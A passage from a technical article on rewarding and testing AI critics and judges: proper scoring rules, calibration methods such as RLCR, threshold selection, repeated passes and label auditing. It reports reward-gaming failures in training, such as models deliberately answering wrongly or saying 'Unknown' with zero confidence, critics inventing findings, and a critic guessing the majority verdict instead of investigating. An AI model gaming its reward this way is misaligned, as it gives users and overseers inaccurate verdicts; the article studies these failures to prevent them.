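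They therefore designed a reward that considers the critique and the revision together. A language model reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revised text, then gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, whether that aspect improved and whether the text still fits the task. Critics trained with this reward improved drafts by 2.78 points, compared with 2.11 for critics rewarded only for the improvement and 1.90 for those rewarded only for the quality of the critique.

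This result supports checking both the finding and its effect, but the reward depends on the judgment of another model, gpt-oss-120B. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 of the revisions, it chose the same best critique out of four for 89.5% of the prompts. This shows that the scores aren't specific to one judge, though both models could share a bias. Critiquing writing also differs from finding bugs, because a draft can nearly always be improved and the critic seldom has to decide that nothing is wrong.

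The combined reward still favours advice that a particular reviser can follow. That is useful if the same reviser will act on the reviews. A critic trained for Qwen3-8B eventually raised that model's writing score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.29 for a critic trained for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The reward is less suitable for reviews that people read. A critic may correctly report a security hole that requires redesigning the program. If the reviser can't do the redesign, CTRL's reward is 0, the same as for an invented bug that leaves the program broken. Meta-verification can give the report full marks, because its rating does not depend on whether anyone fixes the problem.

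## Rewarding the critic for honest confidence

The rewards described so far set the harm of each mistake during training, so the critic learns one balance between false alarms and missed errors. A developer can instead train the critic to state the probability that the work is flawed and let the user choose the threshold for flagging it. Che and colleagues propose this as a remedy for models that learn to stay silent. Each probability also provides evidence about how well the critic judges.

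This only works if the critic earns the most reward by stating the probability that its evidence supports. Many plausible rewards fail this condition.

### Why the error has to be squared

Suppose a program is 70% likely to be flawed, given everything the critic has read, and the critic states a probability *q*. A simple reward is 1 minus the distance between *q* and the truth, which is 1 for a flawed program and 0 for a sound one. The critic earns *q* if the program is flawed and 1 − *q* if it is sound, so its expected reward is:

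0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*

This rises until *q* = 1, so the critic does best to claim certainty. If a fault were less than 50% likely, it would do best to report 0. The linear reward therefore turns the probability back into a verdict with a 50% threshold.

Squaring the distance moves the best answer to 70%:

| Stated probability | Expected linear reward | Expected squared-error reward |
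|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In general, if the true probability is *p*, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The critic cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a *proper scoring rule* and the average squared error the *Brier score* (lower is better). ProCrit rewards high scores for correct work and low scores for incorrect work, but this is not enough to make the scores honest, because the best score also depends on how the reward varies with the score.

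The Brier score, which uses squared error, trains the critic for every flagging threshold at once. Suppose a user flags work whenever *q* is above a threshold *t*, loses 2*t* for a false alarm and loses 2(1 − *t*) for a missed error. With these losses, *t* is the right threshold. If *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average loss is *q*² on sound work and (1 − *q*)² on flawed work, which are the squared errors.

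A developer can also give some thresholds more weight than others. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that honest confidence remains an optimal choice under any weighted average of the penalties in Kalai and colleagues' silence rule. A developer whose users all want thresholds near 80% could therefore penalise errors in that range more heavily.

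Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, undoes the benefit of squaring. Suppose the critic's stated probabilities for one program all lie close to *q*. As *q* increases, the reward rises at a rate of 2(1 − *q*) on a flawed program and falls at a rate of 2*q* on a sound one. Averaged over many similar programs, the rise and fall balance when *q* equals *p*, the fraction that are flawed. But the spread of rewards within each group is proportional to these same rates, so dividing by it cancels them, and a flawed program pushes *q* up as strongly as a sound one pushes it down. If 70 out of 100 such programs are flawed, training therefore moves the critic towards 100%, as the linear reward would.

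*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found this overconfidence in experiments and reports that GRPO without the division stayed calibrated. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, points out that the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes. A developer who uses squared error should therefore remove the division.

### When the model can choose what it is rated on

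A model that rates its own answer can get zero squared error by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of 0. A critic that rates someone else's program cannot do this, because it cannot change whether the program is flawed.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this with a method called RLCR. The model answers a question, states its confidence *q* in the answer and earns:

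correctness − (*q* − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *p* as its confidence, the first term adds *p* on average and the second subtracts *p*(1 − *p*). The expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right.

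The log penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it can break this guarantee. It charges the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so there is no limit to the charge for a confident mistake. The table shows the expected reward for honest confidence:

| Chance that the answer is right | Squared error only | Correctness minus squared error | Correctness minus log penalty |
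|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log penalty, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right earns more by giving an answer it knows to be wrong. A larger bonus for correctness lowers this threshold but never removes it, because the expected log penalty rises infinitely steeply as the chance of being right moves away from 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus removes the incentive to answer wrongly for any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties.

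The same problem can affect critics. If a critic states a confidence for each finding and is rewarded only on squared error, it can get a perfect score by reporting absurd problems with 0% confidence. Adding a point for each real finding removes the incentive to invent problems, but the expected reward for an honestly reported finding is *p*², where *p* is the probability that the finding is real, and this is never negative. The critic therefore gains by reporting every problem it can think of, and the user has to filter them by confidence.

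A critic that gives a verdict and its confidence in that verdict needs a reward for correctness as well as a squared-error penalty on its confidence. With squared error alone, "flawed" at 90% confidence and "sound" at 10% earn the same reward. A critic that states only the probability of a fault in someone else's work avoids this problem.

### Whether models exploit the flaw

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several of these rewards, without dividing by the standard deviation. One dataset consisted of HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several sources. Tan and colleagues removed two sources at random, which made some of the questions much harder. Another was DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems. The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly after training:

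| Reward | HotpotQA, easiest | HotpotQA, hardest | DeepMath, easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The damage on HotpotQA was proportionally greatest on the hardest questions, as the reward formula implies. Doubling the squared error makes the expected reward *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 50%, so the model gains by giving up on questions it will probably get wrong. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

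A trial run on one dataset can miss the problem. Doubling the squared error destroyed accuracy on DeepMath but barely reduced it on BigMath, another mathematics dataset (31.9% against 32.3% on the hardest problems).

A reward can be safe in theory, meaning that it never favours a wrong answer, and still train badly. Tan and colleagues tested a safe reward that combines features of the squared error and the log penalty, and accuracy on the easiest DeepMath problems fell to 33.1%. Accuracy was 53.3% when they instead shrank the log penalty to about a fifth of its size. This smaller penalty is safe as long as the developer limits stated confidence to between about 0.5% and 99.5%.

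### How well models learn to rate their own answers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with relevant paragraphs missing, and separately on 15,000 mathematics problems. They measured *expected calibration error* by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. They also measured *AUROC*, the chance that a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one; a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

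| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR made the model's confidence much more accurate with almost no drop in correct answers. Most of the gain came from the reward. RLCR also includes an instruction to write an analysis of uncertainty, but giving the same instruction to the model trained for correctness alone reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's error was still just 0.09.

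The model was less well calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. When Damani and colleagues tested the HotpotQA model on six other datasets, its average calibration error was 0.21. This was less than half the error of the model trained only for correctness (0.46), but seven times its own error on HotpotQA.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the mathematics training with three models and found a larger loss of accuracy. They tested the models on mathematics and then on six datasets of factual questions and other kinds of reasoning:

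| Model | Mathematics accuracy, correctness only | Mathematics accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error on new tasks, correctness only | Calibration error on new tasks, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.53 | 0.28 |

Lee and Lee were testing a rival method, so they may have tuned RLCR less carefully than its inventors did. In Lee and Lee's method, the model also states its confidence in its reasoning and loses reward if that confidence is high when the answer is wrong. This reduced the error on new tasks to between 0.16 and 0.19, which is still too high for a user who needs a reliable 80% threshold.

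### Critics that rate other models' work

These results do not establish how well a critic can rate work it did not write, but having written the work seems to help little. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had five models predict whether answers from each of five models were right, and found no consistent advantage for models judging their own. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) predicted whether answers were right using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On full test sets of mathematics problems, probes worked as well on another model's activations as on those of the model that wrote the answer. On factual questions, using the answering model's own activations gave a small advantage at most. Full test sets can hide a larger advantage if the models fail on the same questions.

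*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a squared-error reward to train models to judge other models' responses. The judge reads two responses and states the probability that people would prefer the second. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the labels by playing a variety of human characters, so the results show agreement with a simulated population.

After training, Gemma-2-9B agreed with the majority label 87.1% of the time, up from 78.9% when it was only instructed to reason and state a probability. Its calibration error did not improve (0.087 before training, 0.088 after). Qwen-2.5-7B improved on both measures, with agreement rising from 72.4% to 85.8% and calibration error falling from 0.169 to 0.102. A log reward gave worse results for both models. The judges could not change the responses to raise their reward, so that cannot be the reason. The log reward's very large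 penalties for confident mistakes may have made training less stable.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, obtained probabilities from a judge without training it to write them. The company FuturixAI had added an output layer to Qwen3.8-27B and trained it to make general decisions. The judge reads a mathematics problem and an answer, and the layer assigns probabilities to "correct" and "incorrect" without producing any text. Agnihotri and Kapoor then made two corrections:

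1. They asked each question twice, with the options in both orders, and averaged the probabilities. This removes any preference for the option in a particular position.
2. They fitted two numbers, a scale and a shift, to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. The fit lowers a raw probability of 80% that an answer is correct to about 71%.

They froze the judge and used its probability that an answer was correct as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B. They compared it with a judge that used the same underlying model and the same two corrections, but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions. After 100 steps of GRPO without the division, accuracy on 500 competition problems was:

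| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training with the calibrated judge worked as well as training with the answer key, although the judge had no access to reference answers. Its calibration error on the 25,600 answers produced during training was 0.074, about half the ordinary judge's 0.141. The model showed no sign of learning to exploit the judge's errors, since the judge's average probability stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy throughout.

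Better calibration did not clearly produce a better model. The 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge could be due to chance, and each reward had only one training run. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so much of a judge's general tendency to score too high or too low cancels out. In 57% of groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, so neither judge could provide much useful signal. Calibration probably matters more when a person applies a threshold to the probability.

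The same judge can also estimate which step of a solution contains the first error. This gives that person something to check, which a bare probability does not. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested these estimates on 800 failed solutions by having Qwen3-1.7B try again from just before the flagged step and from just after it. The model succeeded 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after it, so the flagged steps often contained real errors. With randomly chosen steps, the two rates were almost the same.

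### Whether confidence means the same for flags and passes

A critic can be calibrated on average and still mislead its users. Suppose it gives 100 flags and 100 passes, all with 80% confidence, and 65 of the flags and 95 of the passes are right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its stated confidence, but a user who sees only the flags will find that just 65% of them are right.

*VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) estimates a judge's reliability separately for each verdict. It records the judge's internal activations just before it gives a verdict. For each possible verdict, it subtracts the average activations of the wrong judgments from those of the right ones. A new judgment gets a high reliability score if its activations point in the same direction as the difference for its verdict.

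One of their tests was a private auditing task in which the judge labels cases "critical" or "non-critical", much as a critic flags or passes work. The table shows AUROC for telling Qwen3-8B's right judgments from its wrong ones:

| Source of the reliability score | Before task training | After task training |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.649 | 0.497 |
| Probability of the chosen verdict | 0.593 | 0.857 |
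| Activations, all verdicts together | 0.671 | 0.848 |
| Activations, each verdict separately | 0.812 | 0.867 |

Before training, separating the verdicts helped a great deal, which suggests that the internal signs of a correct flag differ from those of a correct pass. After supervised training on labelled verdicts, the gain almost disappeared, and on a public test with three verdicts (first response better, second response better, or tie), combining them worked slightly better, at 0.730 against 0.719. Xu and colleagues measured how well each score separates right judgments from wrong ones, so these figures do not show whether flags or passes are right more often.

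The trained judge's stated confidence was no better than chance at indicating whether its verdict was correct, but the probability it assigned to the verdict was informative. Training a critic to give correct verdicts may therefore not teach it to state its confidence accurately. A developer with access to the verdict probabilities should compare them with the stated confidence before choosing which to use.

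### Confidence on unfamiliar work

Judges also lose calibration when the work they judge changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a second experiment on 1,758 problems that Qwen3-1.7B usually failed. The judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct, so it had become too lenient. The base-rate effect described earlier is probably part of the cause, because 36% of the answers used to calibrate the judge were correct.

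At a threshold of 50%, this judge still flagged 35% of correct answers and passed about 10% of wrong ones. Rewards based on its probabilities, with partial credit for correct early steps, raised the model's accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when the rewards came from the answer key. That gap could be due to chance.

The calibration carried over to some subjects better than others. Without new labels, the judge's calibration error was about 0.075 on general-knowledge questions and on instruction-following, 0.088 on graduate-level science and 0.142 on code. Of the programs it gave more than a 90% chance of being correct, only 74% were. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the judge reading the code without running it, so it could miss an unusual input that breaks the program. Refitting the two numbers on 100 labelled programs reduced the error on code to 0.090.

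### When labels make reinforcement learning unnecessary

Reinforcement learning is useful when the developer can observe only the result of the action the model took. A labelled training set for a critic provides more information, because if a program is labelled as flawed, the developer can calculate the squared error for every probability the critic might have stated, not just the one it sampled.

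Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) argue for direct supervised training in *Narrow Decision Models*. They consider a model that assigns a probability to each option, samples one, and gets a reward of 1 − *p* if that option is right and −*p* if it is wrong, where *p* is the probability it assigned to that option. On average, the resulting update is exactly half the update from minimising squared error directly. The two methods therefore have the same optimum, but the direct one avoids the noise from sampling. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies direct training to confidence written as text by scoring the model's whole distribution over the numbers it could write. The paper proves that the best policy is always to write the number closest to the true probability.

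This argument is strongest for a critic that gives its probability immediately. If the critic reasons or runs tests first, supervised training on the final number does not teach it what to investigate. Reinforcement learning can also reward the investigation, because a critic that finds decisive evidence can state a more extreme probability and get a smaller squared error.

The experiments do not settle which method is better. Damani and colleagues trained a separate supervised classifier to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. On mathematics, the classifier matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. When they trained on HotpotQA and tested on other tasks, RLCR had the higher AUROC, 0.68 against 0.58. Lee and Lee's separate estimator for Qwen3-8B also transferred poorly,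 with its AUROC falling from 0.83 on mathematics to 0.57 on new tasks.

In Li and colleagues' experiment with judges, reinforcement learning beat supervised training for Gemma-2-9B, with 87.1% agreement against 83.1%. Both methods used 50,000 labels, one for each of 50,000 comparisons in reinforcement learning and ten for each of 5,000 in supervised training. The wider variety of examples could explain the difference. Fitting a single number to the untrained judge's probabilities, which takes much less computation, gave a slightly lower calibration error than reinforcement learning (0.083 against 0.088), but that judge agreed with the majority only 80.7% of the time.

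## Testing the trained critic and adjusting it

A critic's training reward is a poor guide to how it will behave in use, so a developer needs a separate test:

1. Collect both sound and flawed work that the critic has not seen, from the source it will review. On flawed work alone, a critic that flags everything gets full marks.
2. Report false alarms and missed errors separately, with the number of pieces behind each rate.
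3. Compare critics at equal recall.
4. Check that the findings are real, as well as whether the verdicts are right.
5. Run the critic several times on each piece.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude models on 90 patches that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. Every patch passed the standard tests, but 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, at its high effort setting, approved 25 of the wrong patches and flagged 2 of the 35 correct ones. Its overall accuracy of 70% does not show that almost all its mistakes were missed errors. Thirty-five correct patches are too few to measure the false-alarm rate well, since two false alarms are consistent with a true rate between about 2% and 19%.

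Comparing critics at equal recall matters because a critic can lower its false-alarm rate just by flagging less. If the critics state probabilities, the developer can adjust each one's threshold until they all catch the same share of flaws, and then compare false alarms. If a critic has no threshold, the developer can raise its recall by running it several times and counting everything that any run flags. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, used repeated runs to compare two ways of checking competition proofs. One method checked the proof as written, while the other rewrote it as self-contained modules and checked each one separately. After eight runs, both had found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof.

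Scoring only verdicts can overstate a critic's ability. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs among the 888 in *AdvancedMathBench*, but its score on flawed proofs fell to 55.1% when the meta-verifier also checked its reasons.

Reading the false alarms can show what needs fixing. In 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 false alarms on this benchmark, the model was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a real error. A clearer definition of a fault might remove many of these, but it would do little to help a critic that misunderstands the proofs.

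*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, runs a model several times on each case. It reports the share of cases that the model gets right on every attempt and the share on which all its attempts agree, right or wrong. If a critic nearly always gives the same verdict on repeated runs of the same case but is often wrong, running it again will not help.

### Adjusting precision for the base rate

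Precision on a balanced test set is too optimistic if flaws are rare in use. Suppose a critic has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and reviews 1,000 pieces of work:

| Share of work that is flawed | Caught errors | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The developer can measure recall and the false-alarm rate on a test set with plenty of both sound and flawed work, then calculate precision for the base rate of flawed work expected in use. This assumes that only the base rate differs between the test set and use.

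The same arithmetic gives the share of patches that are correct among those a critic passes. Shen and colleagues considered a stream of patches in which 16.7% are wrong, the share they counted among agents' submissions for Django. Without a reviewer, 83.3% of the patches would be correct, compared with 91.2% of those that Opus 5.5 passes at high effort.

### Signs of a bad reward during training

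A developer can notice many problems before training ends by logging a few numbers on a fixed validation set:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate near 0 | The false-alarm penalty is too large for the critic's current skill, or full marks are easier to earn on sound work | Recall, and whether the last flags before the collapse were mostly right |
| Flag rate near 1 | False alarms cost nothing, or most of the training data is flawed | The flag rate on sound work alone |
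| Reward rises but validation accuracy stays flat | The critic is learning the training mix or exploiting the grader | Accuracy on balanced data, and a sample of highly rewarded reviews |
| Fewer tool calls or less reasoning | Guessing earns almost as much as investigating | Whether the reward depends on evidence |
| More findings per review | An extra finding can earn reward but rarely loses any | Real and invented findings, counted separately |

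Rising reward, flat accuracy and falling tool use appeared together when Arbiter's trial version learned to guess the majority verdict.

A change in the flag rate can be good or bad, so it helps to log the rate separately for sound and flawed work. If both rates rise, the critic has probably become stricter, but if only the rate on flawed work rises, it has become better at finding faults.

A critic that checks less can also pass more patches. At low effort, Opus 5.5 gave 18 of its 90 verdicts without any reasoning. It passed all 18 of those patches, although six were wrong. At high effort it always reasoned first, and it missed 25 wrong patches, compared with 37 at low effort, with no additional false alarms. Shen and colleagues do not claim that the extra checking caused the improvement.

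### When a false alarm is a labelling mistake

If a test set labels a faulty program "correct", a critic that finds the fault appears to raise a false alarm. Farrag (2026) measured the effect of such labelling errors in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* by repeating Jin and Chen's study with six newer models. With the original programs and scoring, and before any labels were corrected, the newer models flagged 20.3% of the programs labelled correct when they had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original study.

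Farrag then audited the labels. In one benchmark, the test code defined its checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 that were supposed to be faulty. Running known faulty programs through the tests is a quick way to catch this kind of mistake. Farrag also applied stronger tests and removed programs whose labels disagreed with the results. Some programs appeared in the benchmark several times, so Farrag counted each one once to avoid counting the same wrong label repeatedly.

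Even after this audit, many labels were wrong. At least one model had flagged 135 of the remaining "correct" programs when asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag compared these programs with their written requirements and looked for inputs that broke them. At least 77 were defective, and 29 were ambiguous. The corrections had a large effect on the measured false-alarm rates:

| What the model had to provide | After the first audit | After checking the disputed programs |
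|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 10.6% | 3.7% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 16.0% | 5.9% |

If 10 of every 100 programs were faulty, the correction would raise the estimated precision of the longer reviews from 41% to 65%. Some of the change depends on how strictly one reads the requirements, because 29 of the programs removed as defective failed only at extreme numerical values. Counting those 29 as correct gives false-alarm rates of 5.0% and 8.7%.

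Checking only the programs that a critic flagged also favours the critic. A false alarm can turn into a caught error, but a faulty program that the critic passed keeps its "correct" label. Farrag therefore used the labels from the first audit for the main results.

Shen and colleagues avoided this bias by rechecking all 90 of their labels against written rules they had agreed on before rescoring the reviews. They relabelled eight "wrong" patches as correct, mostly because the failing test required a detail that the task did not specify, and three "correct" patches as wrong. With the new labels, Opus 5.5's false alarms at high effort fell from 5 out of 30 correct patches to 2 out of 35. For 32 of the 55 patches still labelled wrong, the task may not require what the failing test checks, so some of the passes counted as missed errors may be correct.

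A developer who can't recheck every label can check all the labels that disagree with the critic's verdict and a random sample of those that agree. If one label in a sample of 50 agreements is wrong, then about 10 in a set of 500 are probably wrong. Two people should recheck the labels using the same written rules, without seeing the critic's verdict, and set ambiguous cases aside.

Labelling mistakes lower the scores of strong critics the most. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) read a sample of supposed false alarms on olympiad proofs. Eight of Gemini 3 Pro's ten identified a critical error that the human graders had missed. Of GPT-5's twenty, nine identified critical errors and another nine pointed to minor ones. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B, only one identified a critical error and eighteen were nonsense. The original labels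 therefore make the gap between strong and weak critics look smaller than it is.

Incomplete lists of errors cause the same problem for findings. Barkallah and colleagues tested critics on 100 mathematics papers, but the labels include only the mistakes that the papers' authors later disclosed. The measured number of false findings is an upper limit, because some of them may be real mistakes that were never disclosed.

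### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

If a critic states probabilities, its developer can move the flagging threshold to change the balance between false alarms and missed flaws without retraining. For critics that write findings, Force Sampling Beam Search and written instructions can also change this balance. The developer can choose the threshold by treating the critic's probabilities as accurate, or by finding the threshold that gives the best result within some limit on held-out data (labelled work kept out of training). The second method leaves no margin for chance, so the critic may break the limit on new work.

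Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, used a method called Learn Then Test, which adds a safety margin. The developer sets a *risk budget*, for example that at most 5% of the work the critic passes may be flawed. The method then works as follows:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the held-out data, starting with the one that passes the least work.
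2. For the first threshold, count how many held-out pieces the critic would pass and how many of those are flawed.
3. Calculate the probability of seeing so few flaws if the true share were 5%. If this is at most 10%, accept the threshold and test the next one.
4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one accepted.

To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 5% of the pieces a critic passes are flawed, a test needs at least 45 passed pieces if none of them are flawed, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 10%. If one is flawed, the test needs at least 77.

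Messoudi and Mansar tried three ways of choosing thresholds on six datasets for content moderation, safety and document search. With budgets from 5% to 50%, they counted how often each method exceeded its budget on new test data:

| Method | Budget exceeded |
|---|---|
| Trust the stated probabilities | 42.0% |
| Pick the best threshold on held-out data | 51.7% |
| Learn Then Test | 7.8% |

These percentages cover only the cases in which a method passed some of the test data. Learn Then Test often found no acceptable threshold, particularly for strict budgets. With a budget of 5%, it found one for only 10 of the 47 combinations of model and dataset. In the other cases, the cautious response is to flag everything, which makes the critic useless until the developer improves it or collects more data.

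This budget limits missed errors, but a developer can apply the same test to false alarms. The developer then starts with the candidate threshold that flags the least work and counts only sound held-out pieces. Accepting a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate requires at least 45 sound pieces with no false alarms. This limit still holds if the base rate changes, whereas a limit on the share of flawed work among passes may not. Either limit can fail if the work itself changes, for example when a new model starts writing the code.

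### Combining several passes

A critic that gives only verdicts can judge the same work several times, and the developer can decide how many flags are enough to reject it. Suppose each pass flags 5% of sound work and 40% of flawed work. If eight passes made their mistakes independently, the results would be:

| Flags needed to reject | Sound work rejected | Flawed work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 34% | 98% |
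| 2 of 8 | 6% | 89% |
| 5 of 8 (a majority) | under 0.01% | 17% |

*Pessimistic verification* accepts work only if every pass accepts it. In this example, it catches nearly every flaw but raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 34% (1 − 0.95⁸). A majority vote almost eliminates false alarms but catches fewer flaws than a single pass, because most passes miss each flaw.

Huang and colleagues found that majority voting made almost no difference on proofs, while pessimistic verification kept improving as they added passes. Their most efficient version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. On 300 olympiad proofs, it raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 68% to 84%, but the false-alarm rate also rose from 8% to 14%.

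*AdvancedMathBench* combines pessimistic verification with a reward for sound reasons. Its critic, based on the model Intern-S2-Preview-35B, earns 1 for passing a sound proof or for finding all the relevant errors in a flawed one. It earns 0.75 if it finds the main error but misses lesser ones or adds a few false ones, 0.5 if it rejects a flawed proof for largely wrong reasons, and 0 for a wrong verdict. The table shows results on 94 proofs kept out of training. Each of the last three rows adds a step to the row above:

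| Critic | False-alarm rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.9% | 48.4% |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 33.9% | 27.9% |
| With extra expert-labelled proofs | 43.2% | 20.2% |
| With repaired proofs as sound examples | 18.6% | 23.0% |
| With eight passes that must all accept | 20.6% | 15.0% |

Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts reduced missed errors by about five points and barely changed false alarms. With only 94 proofs, this reduction could be due to chance. The training data had a much larger effect on false alarms. The extra proofs were mostly flawed, which made the critic more inclined to reject. To restore the balance, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs using experts' suggestions, then added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models had accepted. This cut the false-alarm rate by more than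 half.

The eight passes in the last row mostly repeated each other's verdicts. If they had been independent, with a false-alarm rate of 18.6% per pass, they would have rejected 81% of the sound proofs, but they rejected only 20.6%. Missed errors would also have almost disappeared, but 15.0% remained.

A critic that wrongly flags an average of 5% of sound programs per pass may flag more of them over several passes, depending on whether its errors repeat. If every sound program has an independent 5% chance of being flagged on each pass, eight passes will flag about 34% of them at least once. If the critic flags the same 5% every time, eight passes will still flag only 5%. Real critics fall between these cases, because some work is harder to judge and some misunderstandings recur on every pass. Using different random seeds does not remove these shared causes (*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably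 Reuse Intermediate Results?*, 2026).

Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) uses a formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. A developer should therefore measure both error rates with one, two, four and eight passes instead of calculating the multi-pass rates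 from a single pass.

Changing how the critic examines the work can help more than repeating the same check. Barkallah and colleagues had GPT-5.5 look for errors in 16 research-level proofs. When it read each proof as written, it found 54% of the errors that human referees had reported, and further runs added almost nothing. When it checked each proof in separate modules, it found 66% in one run and 71% with more runs.

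For code, running the critic's proposed fix gives new evidence about whether its flag is correct. Farrag tested a filter, designed by Jin and Chen, that cancels a flag if the fix behaves exactly like the original program on a set of generated inputs, or if the fix fails where the original works. The filter cancelled 62 of 195 false alarms on Python programs, which lowered the false-alarm rate from 12.5% to 8.6%. It also cancelled 11 correct flags in roughly 2,700 reviews of faulty programs.
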